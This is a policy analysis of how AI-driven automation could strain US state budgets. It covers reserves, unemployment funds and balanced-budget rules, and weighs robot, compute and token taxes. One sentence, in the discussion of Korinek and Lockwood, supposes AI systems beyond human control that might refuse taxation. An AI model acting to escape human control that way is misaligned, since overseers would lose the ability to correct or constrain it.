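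That is unlikely, but stock pay makes it hard to rule out. Suppose a tenth of withholding comes from stock pay, which rises 50 percent in a year, and the rest comes from cash pay, which rises 3.4 percent. Total withholding then grows 8.1 percent, as it did in California. If cash pay had not grown, the total would still have risen 5 percent. Withholding totals in California therefore reflect the stock market more than jobs. An Ohio city that taxes wages and has few technology companies would be a better place to look.

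California's other taxes show no sign of an AI slump or boom among ordinary households. Through April 2026, sales tax receipts were 0.3 percent above forecast, and the Department of Finance said consumer spending was largely as expected. Its forecast for 2026 personal income growth was the same in May as in January, even though it had identified another $16.8 billion in revenue. The department noted a softer job market but did not attribute it to AI.

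The effects of AI are hard to separate from other causes. The Department of Finance lists the Iran war, tariffs and stricter immigration policy, each of which could slow hiring or reduce the number of workers. The pandemic-era surge in technology hiring also ended about when ChatGPT was released, and borrowing costs rose, so companies had reasons other than AI to cut staff.

Federal job cuts make it harder to measure AI's effect by comparing states. Digital Planet ranks the District of Columbia, Virginia and Maryland among the places most exposed to AI. Many federal employees also live there, which is why the cuts lowered Maryland's tax forecast. A comparison of exposed and unexposed places in 2025 would find worse results in the exposed ones even if AI had no effect. Leaving out the Washington area would help, but it would also remove some of the places where AI should matter most.

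Federal tax law affects corporate tax figures too. The July 2025 budget law lets companies building data centers deduct a great deal of equipment at once, which lowers their taxable profits in states that follow the federal rules. A drop in a state's corporate tax revenue could therefore come from this law, from a weak economy, or from AI spending that the law made cheaper. The law does not explain every drop, since California's tax data show that taxable corporate profits fell 2 percent in 2024, before the law existed.

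The best evidence that AI has affected jobs is still the pullback in entry-level hiring, though the Tax Foundation doubts that AI is the main cause. Even if it is, the effect on state revenue would be small. The state in the earlier example collects $1,200 a year in income tax on a $40,000 starter job. If employers there left 50,000 such jobs unfilled, the state would lose $60 million a year, or less than 0.3 percent of its $22 billion in revenue. It would lose more in later years, when the people in those jobs would have received raises.

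## Why does speed matter when budgets must balance?

A state can absorb a loss of 0.3 percent of its revenue without most residents noticing. It can also absorb 9 percent, the loss in the earlier worked example, if the loss is spread over enough years. Suppose the example state's revenue of $22 billion would grow 2 percent a year after inflation without automation. If automation removes 9 percent over twenty years, revenue still grows about 1.5 percent a year and reaches $29.7 billion. If automation removes the same 9 percent over three years, revenue falls to $21.2 billion.

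In the slow case the state never has to lay anyone off. It can hire a little less each year as teachers and clerks retire, and the legislature has ten or twenty sessions in which to change the tax code. Governors prefer to cut this way when they can. Their proposed budgets for fiscal 2027 eliminated vacant positions in 14 states and laid people off in only four, according to the spring edition of NASBO's *Fiscal Survey of States* (White 2026). But vacancies open only as fast as people leave, and often not in the offices a state would choose to shrink.

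### What the rules require

Every state except Vermont has some kind of balanced-budget rule, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are state balanced budget requirements and how do they work?*, but the rules apply at different points in the year. In 2021, 45 states required the governor to propose a balanced budget, 44 required the legislature to pass one and 41 required the governor to sign one. Only 35 prohibited the state from carrying a deficit into the next year. That last rule matters most when revenue drops after the budget has passed. Louisiana and Wisconsin can address a deficit in the next budget. In Connecticut, the comptroller must cover it from the reserve fund, and the governor's next budget must cover whatever is left.

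A year-end balance rule forces deeper cuts when a state discovers a shortfall late. Suppose the example state learns in January, halfway through its fiscal year, that revenue will come in 3 percent short. It has already spent half of its $22 billion budget, so closing the $660 million gap means cutting 6 percent from what remains. A new tax would bring in little before the fiscal year ends in June.

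Balanced-budget rules also usually cover only the operating budget and exempt bond-financed building projects and pension funds, so a state can balance its budget this year by putting less into pensions than it will eventually owe.

States can also get around the rules by delaying payments. A payment counts when the cash leaves the account, so a state that sends its schools $500 million a month can pay June's money in July and improve this year's books by $500 million. The next year then has thirteen payments, unless the state delays June's again, which avoids the extra payment but saves nothing new. California used $10 billion of informal borrowing and payment delays to balance its fiscal 2026 budget, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. The Legislative Analyst's Office called the result a "new wall of debt". These methods can carry a state through a bad year, but they help much less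 if revenue never comes back.

The Tax Policy Center associates strict rules with less debt, lower borrowing costs and larger surpluses that states can save. But states with strict rules also cut their budgets more when a deficit appears. According to the Tax Policy Center, the Urban Institute's *Budget Processes and the Great Recession* (2018) found this for the two decades before the 2008 recession and a stronger effect between 2008 and 2015. The cuts came when residents most needed the services, and they took more income out of economies that were already shrinking.

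Automation complicates the case against strict balanced-budget rules. In an ordinary recession, a state is right to wait because revenue recovers. If automation has permanently lowered revenue, waiting only adds debt, and a rule that makes the legislature act early may do some good.

### What happened after 2008

The 2007-09 recession is the best measured example of a fast revenue loss. States' general fund revenue fell 8.0 percent in fiscal 2009 and another 2.5 percent in fiscal 2010, according to NASBO's *Spring 2025 Fiscal Survey* (2025). That left it about 10 percent below its fiscal 2008 level, which it did not pass again until fiscal 2013.

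The recovery looks much slower after inflation. Chaining NASBO's inflation-adjusted changes together puts revenue 13 percent below its 2008 level in 2010, 10 percent below in 2012 and 7 percent below in 2014. A state whose revenue returned to its 2008 dollar amount in 2013 could not afford the staff it had in 2008.

State and local governments cut roughly 700,000 jobs between 2008 and 2013, about half of them in local schools, and took about a decade to return to their previous employment level. States also cut aid to schools, and in many states funding per pupil was still below its 2008 level in the mid-2010s.

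Federal aid made the first two years less severe. The 2009 stimulus law temporarily raised the federal share of Medicaid costs, which freed state money for other things, and gave states grants meant largely for schools. Most of that help had ended by the second half of 2011, when revenue was still far below its pre-recession level after adjusting for inflation. The aid postponed some cuts and prevented others, but it was designed for a shorter slump than the one states had.

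In 2020 and 2021 Congress gave much more. It raised the Medicaid share again within weeks of the first lockdowns, sent households checks that they spent on taxable goods, and in 2021 set aside $350 billion for state, local, territorial and tribal governments. Nineteen states cut their budgets partway through fiscal 2020 because revenue fell short. Seven did so in fiscal 2021 and none in fiscal 2022, according to White. By the end of fiscal 2023, states had accumulated $416 billion in unexpected surpluses.

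Federal aid can therefore prevent nearly all the damage from a sudden loss of revenue if it is large and comes early. Rising stock prices and inflation also raised tax revenue in the 2021 recovery, so it is hard to tell how much of that recovery was due to aid. The states were not entitled to the aid, and Congress would have to vote for it again during a shock that would also reduce federal revenue.

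### Rainy-day funds

States have much larger rainy-day funds, the savings they set aside for shortfalls, than they did before the pandemic. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Fiscal 50*, the median state could have run on its fund alone for 47.9 days at the end of fiscal 2026, or about 13.1 percent of a year's general fund spending. That was down from 54.5 days in 2024, after the first two consecutive declines outside a recession since at least 2000. Including the leftover money in states' general funds, White puts total balances at 23.5 percent of spending for fiscal 2026 and expects 20.2 percent a year later.

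States vary widely around the median. At the end of fiscal 2025, Wyoming had enough for 320 days and New Jersey had nothing, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Reserves & Balances* (2026). Wyoming saves so much because its severance taxes rise and fall with energy prices, and it has one of the smallest shares of jobs at risk in Digital Planet's ranking. Washington State, which is among the most exposed, had enough for 12.8 days.

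Some states save automatically. Maryland sets aside some or all of its income tax revenue from sources other than withholding, such as payments on investment gains, when that revenue exceeds its ten-year average. A similar rule would suit a state whose residents are making large gains on AI shares, because it would save part of the revenue from the boom for years when wages might fall. Reserves can give a state time to close a lasting gap between revenue and spending, but Pew warns that they can't close it themselves.

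### Unemployment funds

The payroll tax that feeds each state's unemployment trust fund applies to only a small part of each worker's pay, which in some states, including California and Florida, is the first $7,000 a year. At a rate of 3 percent, the employer of someone earning $80,000 pays $210 a year. If that person loses the job and collects $450 a week for 26 weeks, the fund pays out $11,700, equal to about 56 years of the employer's tax for that worker. The system works because few workers lose their jobs in most years, but mass layoffs can empty a fund quickly.

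The Department of Labor measures the strength of a state's unemployment fund by comparing its balance with the average cost of benefits in the three most expensive of the last twenty years. It expresses both as a share of total wages in the state, then divides the balance by the cost. For example, a fund with $2 billion in a state with $300 billion of wages holds 0.67 percent of wages. If benefits averaged 1 percent of wages in those three years, the fund's score is 0.67, enough to pay about eight months of benefits at that rate.

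The recommended score is 1, enough for a full year. At the start of 2026, only 18 of 53 state and territorial funds reached it, down from 31 at the start of 2020, according to the Department of Labor's budget outlook. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2026) reports that the state's fund has a record balance but still falls short. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, finds that states that don't raise the taxable portion of wages as wages grow are less prepared for their costliest years.

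The score is also based on the assumption that the next bad year will resemble earlier ones. If all 9.3 million people who lose jobs in Digital Planet's median case collected $400 a week for 26 weeks, benefits would cost about $97 billion. The funds together should hold about $65 billion, net of loans, at the end of fiscal 2026. They would probably lose less than $97 billion, because many people would find work sooner and employers would keep paying in, but ordinary layoffs would add to the claims.

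When a state's unemployment fund runs out, the state can borrow from the federal government to keep paying benefits. Ohio's fund ran out in 2009 and the state borrowed $2.6 billion, according to a news report that the Center for Jobs republished. If a state takes too long to repay, the federal government raises its unemployment tax on employers there. That is awkward during rapid automation, because the higher tax makes workers slightly more expensive just as companies are deciding whether to replace them.

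Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October 2026 that would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Longer benefits would help laid-off workers keep spending, which supports sales tax revenue. The effect on state funds depends on who pays for the added weeks.

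### Medicaid, and the law of 2025

The federal government pays a larger share of Medicaid costs in poorer states. For most groups of patients the share comes from a formula:

federal share = 1 − 0.45 × (state income per person / national income per person)²

The regular federal share of Medicaid costs is 55 percent in a state with average income per person and at least 50 percent in every state. If income in an average state falls 5 percent relative to the country's, its share rises to about 59 percent. But the formula uses a three-year average of income that ends almost two years before the money arrives, so a drop in income in 2026 would start to raise the share in October 2028 and take full effect two years later. The share wouldn't change if income fell equally everywhere, and it would barely change in a state where residents' dividends rose by as much as their wages fell.

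About 40 states have expanded Medicaid to more adults, and the federal government pays 90 percent of the cost for most of those added. These states therefore pay fairly little when a laid-off office worker joins the program. From the end of 2026, however, they must apply work requirements to many of these adults, and someone who can't find a job or meet the requirements another way could lose coverage. That would lower the state's bill but leave hospitals with more patients who can't pay.

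The work requirements come from the July 2025 federal budget law, which also phases in other costs to the states into the next decade. States began paying more of the cost of running food assistance in October 2026. Between fiscal 2028 and 2030, many may also have to pay part of the benefits for the first time, depending on their payment error rates. From 2028 to 2032, the law also tightens limits on the taxes on hospitals and other health care providers that states use to pay their share of Medicaid. Pew expects the annual cost to all states together to reach tens of billions of dollars. New York alone projects $3.4 billion for fiscal 2027 (Dadayan and Schwabish, *Slowdown Season*).

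The change to food assistance matters most for automation. Until now, when people lost jobs and signed up, the federal government paid for all of their food benefits, so the money entered a state's economy at no cost to its budget. A state that has to pay part of the benefits will owe more when its revenue falls.

Borrowing offers little more, since few states can borrow openly to pay teachers.

### How long would the money last?

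A simple test compares the median rainy-day fund, 13.1 percent of a year's spending, with three sizes of revenue loss. It measures each loss against the cost of maintaining current services and assumes the state makes no cuts, raises no taxes and gets no federal aid. In the first column, revenue drops once and stays down. In the second, it drops again by the same percentage every year, as it might while automation spreads.

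| Revenue loss (percent) | Years the fund lasts after a single lasting drop | Years the fund lasts if the drop repeats every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

If revenue falls 3 percent each year, the gap is 3 percent of spending in the first year, 5.9 percent in the second and 8.7 percent in the third, and the fund runs out midway through the third year. Using all balances, which equal 23.5 percent of spending, would cover the gaps for about three and a half years. Washington State's fund in 2025 would have covered a 6 percent loss for about seven months.

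On paper, the median state's current reserves would nearly have been enough to cover its budget gaps after the 2008 recession. If spending had stayed at its 2008 level in dollars, the gaps from 2009 to 2012 would have added up to about 24 percent of one year's budget, almost exactly what states now hold in total balances. Those gaps closed because revenue recovered. After a permanent loss of revenue, they would stay open, and the state would have to cut spending or raise taxes once its reserves ran out.

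Digital Planet's figures suggest which rows are plausible. Losing 7.5 percent of wages, its median case, would cost the example state about 6 percent of its revenue, which is about 1 percent a year over five years or 3 percent a year over two. Losing 15 percent, its highest estimate, over two years would cost about 6 percent a year. These estimates are probably too high because they leave out tax on the added profit. But the test understates the strain on states by assuming that their other costs grow no faster than revenue, when Medicaid has been growing much faster. Ordinary revenue growth would offset only a small loss. The median forecast among 31 states is for tax revenue to rise 2.3 percent in fiscal 2027, before adjusting for inflation, according to Dadayan and Schwabish.

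If the 9 percent loss instead built up over twenty years, the gap would widen by less than half a percentage point a year, and the same fund would last about seven years even if the legislature did nothing.

### Is automation likely to be that fast?

Past automation suggests that the change will be slow. Industrial robots lowered total American pay by less than 1 percent over 14 years, and the labor share fell ten percentage points over about three decades. Companies have to reorganize work before a new technology saves them much, and contracts, licensing rules and worried customers slow them further. At that pace, legislatures can adjust taxes in time. The example state could replace its lost $2 billion by raising what it collects on capital income from 2 percent to 2.8 percent, in small steps over twenty legislative sessions, provided it can tax that income.

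Recent figures fit this view. Blake notes that AI has not caused widespread unemployment. In the fall 2026 edition of NASBO's *Fiscal Survey of States*, most states reported that fiscal 2027 revenue was on or above target so far.

AI could spread faster than factory robots did. A factory has to buy a robot, install it and rebuild a production line around it, while an insurer can start using an AI service through computers it already has. Tax law, meanwhile, can be slow to change even when the problem is obvious. States waited from 1992, when the Supreme Court ruled against them, until 2018 for the power to make out-of-state online sellers collect sales tax. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) calls the pace of job loss uncertain and argues that governments should prepare anyway. For a state, saving too little is worse than saving too much,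 because it leads to layoffs in schools rather than a delay in some spending.

One sign of rapid automation would be a sustained fall in the labor share of income. A drop of a full percentage point a year for several years in a row would be new. Another sign would be output and pay moving in opposite directions, since they usually fall together in a recession. If a state's economy kept growing while income tax withholding, excluding stock pay, fell for two years, automation would be a much more likely cause than a recession.

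States already collect better evidence than this. Employers report each worker's pay to the unemployment system every quarter, so a state can follow the accountants and claims clerks who were laid off in 2025 and see how many are back at their old pay, how many earn less and how many have no wages. If most recover within a year or so, the income tax loss is temporary. If they don't, and the same thing happens to the next year's group, the state faces the repeated losses in the second column of the table. It would need two or three years of records to be sure, and the median reserve would last two and a half years with losses of 3 percent a year.

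## Would a tax on robots, computing power or AI output work?

If a state's losses last longer than its reserves, it needs a new source of money. The most widely discussed option is a tax on whatever replaced the workers.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates popularized the idea in February 2017. He argued that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so a robot doing the same work should be taxed "at a similar level" (Morris, 2017). He hoped the tax would slow automation for a while and pay for other jobs, such as caring for elderly people (Delaney, 2017). That same month, the European Parliament voted on rules for robotics and rejected a call to consider a robot tax. South Korea came closer in August 2017, when its government proposed a cut of up to two percentage points in a tax credit for companies that invest in automation. The press called this the world's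 first robot tax, although it only reduced a subsidy.

The newer proposals are mostly about AI. Gates renewed his call in August 2026 and now wants to tax both robots and tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process and that AI companies use for billing (Fortune, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that he disagreed. The designs in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) range from water fees on data centers to wealth taxes.

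Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that AI companies would pay into for workers, but he has not said how much they would pay or whether the payment would be a tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Senator Bernie Sanders at first wanted to end the immediate write-off for equipment and add a tax on automating technology. His 2026 bill would instead require the biggest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a public fund. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) reports estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and that a 5 percent dividend would pay each American about $1,000 in the first year. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Mollenkamp's *Sovereign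 Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*.

### What would the tax fall on?

A tax on machines could be a yearly fee per robot, a percentage of the purchase price, or the loss of a tax break. The law would first have to define a robot. Under Acemoglu and Restrepo's definition, which requires a machine to run without an operator, a company could avoid the tax by having someone press a button. The definition also leaves out software, such as a program that would replace an insurance clerk.

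A charge on firms that replace workers avoids the need to define a machine, but the tax office has to work out why each job disappeared. That is fairly easy when a call center replaces its staff with chatbots, but much harder in a case Wamhoff and colleagues raise, where a law firm that uses AI hires fewer paralegals and lays nobody off. They also point out that a new company that never hired anyone would owe nothing, so the charge would favor it over an established competitor. Some early proposals based the tax on sales per employee. ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* objects that this would penalize any company for being productive.

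American employers already pay something like a layoff charge, because laying off more people raises their unemployment insurance rate. *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, by Muresianu for the Tax Foundation, argues that this discourages hiring, since employers avoid taking on people they might have to let go. A larger charge would presumably discourage hiring further, which would hurt job seekers, including laid-off workers.

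A compute tax falls on chips or on the calculations they perform. A company can avoid it by running its models in another country, and AI firms are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico, according to ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026). Data centers' electricity use is easier to measure, and Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed taxing it at one cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxable use. Data centers with their own generators might escape the tax, because no utility meters their power.

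A token tax applies to the use of AI models, either as a fixed amount per token or as a percentage of what the customer pays. The fixed amount is easier to avoid because each AI company decides what counts as a token, and the same question can use different numbers of tokens in different models. A company can avoid either version by running a free model on its own machines, where there is no sale to tax.

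### Does the tax code already favor machines?

Gates argues that the tax system pushes employers toward machines, because employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually write off a robot immediately. Muresianu replies that companies can also deduct wages in full, and that the tax system still treats many long-lived assets less favorably than wages.

Wamhoff and colleagues compare a $500,000 machine with an employee who earns $500,000 over ten years. The company can deduct the machine's full price in the first year but can deduct wages only as it pays them. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, each deduction saves $105,000, and the saving on the machine comes sooner. But as Muresianu says, a company that pays cash for the machine also spends the money sooner, so the tax treatment favors neither. It favors the machine when the company borrows to buy it, because the company can deduct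 the full price in the first year and the interest too. The government can then end up subsidizing the purchase.

Payroll tax is the other difference, and whether it encourages automation depends on who really pays it. ITIF cites research that the employer's share comes out of wages. If all of it does, abolishing the tax would raise pay and leave the cost of employing someone unchanged, so the tax gives a company no reason to buy a robot. If pay can't fall, for example because of a minimum wage, the tax makes the worker more expensive.

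Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that taxes on workers, companies and investors add up to an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent on labor. The rate on equipment and software was about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. In their model, moving to the best mix of taxes, with lower taxes on labor and higher taxes on capital in general, would raise employment by about 4 percent. They recommend a special tax on automation only if this broader change is impossible.

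Ending a tax break is also simpler than creating a new tax, because the tax office already knows what the company deducted. Senator Mark Warner's bill would stop data centers from deducting equipment costs immediately unless they meet environmental and energy standards. Tax Foundation analysts quoted by Leddy warn that the bill might push data centers overseas.

### Why economists usually leave machines untaxed

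Suppose a task costs an insurer $100 if a person does it and $95 if software does it. A 10 percent tax on the software raises its cost to $104.50, so the insurer keeps the person. The tax raises nothing, and the task costs $5 more than it needed to. If the government taxes insurance policies instead, the insurer still chooses the cheaper method and the government collects revenue. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a general version of this in 1971, and economists have since tended to recommend taxing what people buy and earn rather than the inputs to production.

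The proof assumes that the government has a better way to help the displaced person. In practice it may not, because an income tax treats a welder who competes with robots the same as a cook on the same pay. A small tax on robots helps the welder more precisely, by raising the welder's wage a little. Three studies estimate how large this tax should be.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models workers who chose routine jobs years ago and can't switch. In the model, it is best to tax robots while these people are still working, at about 5 percent in the first decade. The rate then falls to zero as they retire, since younger people can choose other careers. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) uses estimates of how robots changed pay at different wage levels to arrive at a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. *Optimal Taxation of Robots*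 (Thuemmel, 2023) finds that the best tax for the United States is small and brings small benefits, and that both the tax and its benefits become negligible as robots get cheaper.

These taxes would add little to a government's budget. Altindag and colleagues' estimates of disability savings imply that about 200,000 robots are in use. If each were worth $100,000, a 3.7 percent tax would raise $740 million nationwide.

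The argument may not carry over to AI either. It works for robots because they mostly replaced modestly paid workers, so protecting those workers' wages reduced inequality. If AI replaces software developers and financial professionals, a tax that protected their pay would increase inequality. Thuemmel's model allows for this, since the optimal policy in it can be either a tax on robots or a subsidy.

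Taxing machines that replace people could also change what companies invent. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) argue that such a tax would lead companies to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but that it would stop having this effect once human labor has lost most of its value.

### Tax consumption first and machines much later

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what a government should tax if AI takes over most work. (Brookings notes that Korinek has an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council.) They divide the transition into two stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the work, but people are still the consumers. In the second, AI systems also use much of what the economy produces.

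In the first stage, taxes on wages gradually stop being enough. If s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

With ε at 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, and 37 percent when it is 45 percent. No government needs that much from wages alone. But if the labor share fell to 10 percent, the tax could raise at most 9.5 percent of output, at a rate of about 95 percent.

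Korinek and Lockwood mainly recommend taxing consumption at this stage. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25 percent tax on purchases equals a 20 percent tax on both. Someone with no job who lives on $1 million of AI shares would pay nothing under a wage tax, but the tax on purchases would reduce what those shares can buy to $800,000 worth of goods. Unlike a tax on the yearly return to capital, a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving or investment, because the owner pays only on spending.

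Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent, which is high by American standards, to raise as much as all current federal, state and local taxes. At rates like that, people have more reason to evade the tax or do things themselves, for instance washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Governments might then tax some goods more than others, or also tax ordinary returns to capital.

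Korinek and Lockwood also recommend taxing economic rents, meaning returns above what it takes to get someone to make an investment. Suppose an AI company would build a data center for a return of 8 percent but earns 30 percent because it has no serious competitor. The government could tax most of the other 22 points and the company would still build it. Land is the classic source of rent because nobody can make more of it. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits and perhaps data that nobody can copy. But rent is hard to identify. A 30 percent return may be the reward for a risky investment on which nine other companies lost money, and taxing it heavily would discourage similar investments.

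A corporate tax can come close to taxing only rents if companies can deduct all their investment immediately but not their interest, and if the government shares their losses as well as their gains. Muresianu, who opposes special taxes on AI, suggests a corporate tax that concentrates on unusually high profits. Such a tax would raise little for now from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Ramzanali says are not profitable. The profits are at companies like Nvidia and Microsoft, which sell the chips and computing.

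Taxes on computing power and robots become a main source of revenue only in the second stage. If AI systems own most of the machines and reinvest what they earn, little of the economy's output is sold to consumers, so a sales tax would miss most of it. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the AI systems' capital to harvesting a growing forest. Taking more now leaves less to grow and tax later, so the best rate depends on how patient people are. In their simplest model, the best tax is 4 percent of that capital each year, because people value next year's consumption about 4 percent less than this year's. With other plausible assumptions, it is about 11 percent.

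Public ownership of AI shares, which Korinek and Lockwood favor as preparation for both stages, works as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little but wage taxes still come in. If AI replaces most workers, the shares are likely to earn more just as wage taxes shrink. But Korinek and Lockwood describe a government buying shares with tax revenue, while Sanders would take the shares directly. That raises the same worry about expropriation that leads Korinek and Lockwood to avoid one-time wealth taxes.

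Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, replied to an early draft of the paper in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025). He agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes but doubts this is much of a change. Most rich countries already have them, and Americans can shelter so much of their savings from tax that their income tax resembles a consumption tax. He also doesn't think taxing capital is radical. Countries already tax dividends and profits, perhaps because voters see the economic system as fairer when owners pay. If AI made its owners enormously rich, that fairness would matter more than some lost investment.

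Weinzierl is more worried about people who lose their work. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government can help them only by sending everyone the same payment. He would rather use the tax revenue to subsidize work, including currently unpaid work that means a lot to the person doing it. Korinek and Lockwood answer that tying help to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work. Weinzierl also asks why AI systems beyond human control would let anyone tax them. The harvesting model doesn't address this question, since it assumes the government can collect the tax.

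### The case for a token tax

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, that a token tax is the most practical of these ideas. They propose adding a percentage to the customer's bill. The main advantage is that the revenue goes to the government where the customer is. A company that moved its servers to a low-tax country would still owe Greece the tax on its Greek customers' bills. That answers ITIF's objection that AI companies would move abroad, though not for a compute tax, which falls on the servers themselves.

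To stop companies from underreporting, Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check token counts against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort inspectors would examine the model itself. They concede that nobody has solved the first two steps, so inspection would be necessary today. The scheme would also work less well when the AI company owns the cloud, because the company would be checking its own token counts.

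They prefer taxing tokens to taxing calculations because models keep getting more efficient. If a model learns to write the same website with half the calculations, a compute tax collects half as much although the work is worth the same. A fixed charge per token would avoid this loss. But the token tax in their example is a percentage of the price, so if competition halves the price when the cost of computing halves, its revenue halves too.

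The bigger difficulty is deciding which customers should pay. Irwin and colleagues, following Korinek and Lockwood, would tax only final consumers, so a person who subscribes to a chatbot would pay and an insurer that uses AI for claims would not. This avoids taxing an input, but it exempts most of the AI that replaces workers. The government would collect revenue from the insurer's AI use only if it taxed the insurance that customers bought.

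Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, introduced in August 2026, would tax business use as well. Asked about the argument that taxing inputs is inefficient, Casar said in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* that revenue from a tax on AI would grow as unemployment grows, while company profits may have nothing to do with AI. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the money would pay for jobs in areas such as child care and housing, through grants that states and cities could apply for. Unless Congress allowed it, the money would not replace the income tax revenue that pays a state's existing teachers.

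The bill would also tax companies that run free models themselves if they use those models to cut workforce costs. This raises the same problem as the law firm that hires fewer paralegals, because someone has to show what the company used the model for.

### How much would it raise?

According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, Casar's tax would start at 2 percent of the market value of the tokens a company processes or 3 percent of its AI sales, whichever is greater. A company would owe the sales-based amount unless its tokens were worth more than one and a half times what customers paid. For example, a company that bundles AI into its office software and charges $1 million for tokens worth $3 million would owe $60,000 on the tokens instead of $30,000 on the sales. The rates would rise once unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, passed 5 percent.

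Suppose the companies covered sell $100 billion of AI services a year, roughly the industry's present size. At 3 percent, the tax would raise $3 billion, or 0.06 percent of what American state and local governments take in. In Digital Planet's median case, workers lose $757 billion a year. If states and cities collect 6 percent of wages, as in the earlier example, they would lose about $45 billion a year, 15 times what the tax would raise.

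AI sales would grow if AI replaced that many people, but the tax would still fall short because AI is cheaper than the workers it replaces. The table shows what happens at different AI prices when AI replaces a clerk who earns $60,000 and pays $3,600 in state income and sales tax.

| Yearly cost of the AI | Revenue from a 3 percent tax | Tax rate needed to raise $3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $60 | 180 percent |
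| $10,000 | $300 | 36 percent |
| $30,000 | $900 | 12 percent |
| $50,000 | $1,500 | 7.2 percent |

The state also collects some tax on the money the employer saves, so it would not need the full $3,600. But the table leaves out the clerk's federal taxes. Social Security and Medicare alone take 15.3 percent of pay, counting the worker's and the employer's shares. If the AI cost $10,000, taxing it "at a similar level", as Gates put it, would take a rate above 100 percent.

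Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, in the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point to a conflict between Gates's two aims in 2017, slowing automation and raising money, because a tax that slows AI down a lot leaves little to tax. The table suggests that this conflict is mild for the jobs AI does most cheaply. With a 36 percent tax, the $10,000 AI costs $13,600, and the employer still replaces the clerk and pays the tax. The tax would save jobs only where AI is barely cheaper than a person.

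The harm would come from taxing uses of AI that replace nobody. ITIF cites drug development, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and argues that higher costs would deter small firms most. If a hospital can spend $10,000 on AI that finds $12,000 of billing errors its staff never had time to look for, a 36 percent tax would raise the cost to $13,600. The hospital would drop the AI, no clerk would get a job, and the government would collect nothing. A tax office can't easily tell this hospital from one that fired its billing staff, so a rate high enough to replace the lost wage taxes would hit both.

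## What can one state or province tax when firms and owners can move?

An employer facing a national tax on AI can pay it or stop using the AI. If only one state charged the tax, the employer could also move the work to another state. That option limits almost every way a state or province could replace lost wage taxes, though some tax bases are much harder to move than others.

### How tax competition works

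Suppose a state raises a tax from 5 to 6 percent on a base of $10 billion, expecting another $100 million. Each $1 billion of the base that leaves reduces revenue by $60 million. If a twentieth of the base leaves, the state loses $30 million of the expected gain, and if a sixth leaves, it gains nothing. The federal government loses nothing when a company moves from Oregon to Texas, so a tax increase that would raise revenue if adopted nationally can lose money for a state that adopts it alone.

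States can also cut rates to attract a neighbor's employers. The neighbor may match the cut, and both then collect less from the same companies. Economists call this tax competition, and not all of them consider it harmful, since a government that can lose residents has a reason to spend their money well. A book edited by the economists David Agrawal, James Poterba and Owen Zidar examines when tax competition promotes efficiency and when it undermines fairness and stable budgets (UC Irvine, *Policy Responses to Tax Competition*, 2025).

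Land can't move, and consumption moves little because most people shop near home or have goods delivered there. Residents move if the tax difference is large enough, and rich ones can do so more easily. Companies can put servers and staff almost anywhere. When they go elsewhere, the people who stay, such as the electricians who would have wired a data center, bear much of the cost.

How easily a base can escape a tax depends partly on the law. Before states could make most online sellers collect sales tax, people could avoid a city's tax by shopping online. Agrawal, in *The Internet as a Tax Haven?*, found that where internet penetration was one standard deviation higher, large municipalities had sales tax rates 0.15 percentage points lower, a difference equal to 16 percent of the average rate. In states where many online sellers did collect the tax, wider internet use raised rates in some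 places, because buyers paid their hometown's tax on online purchases.

### Old trade-offs, according to Agrawal and Fox

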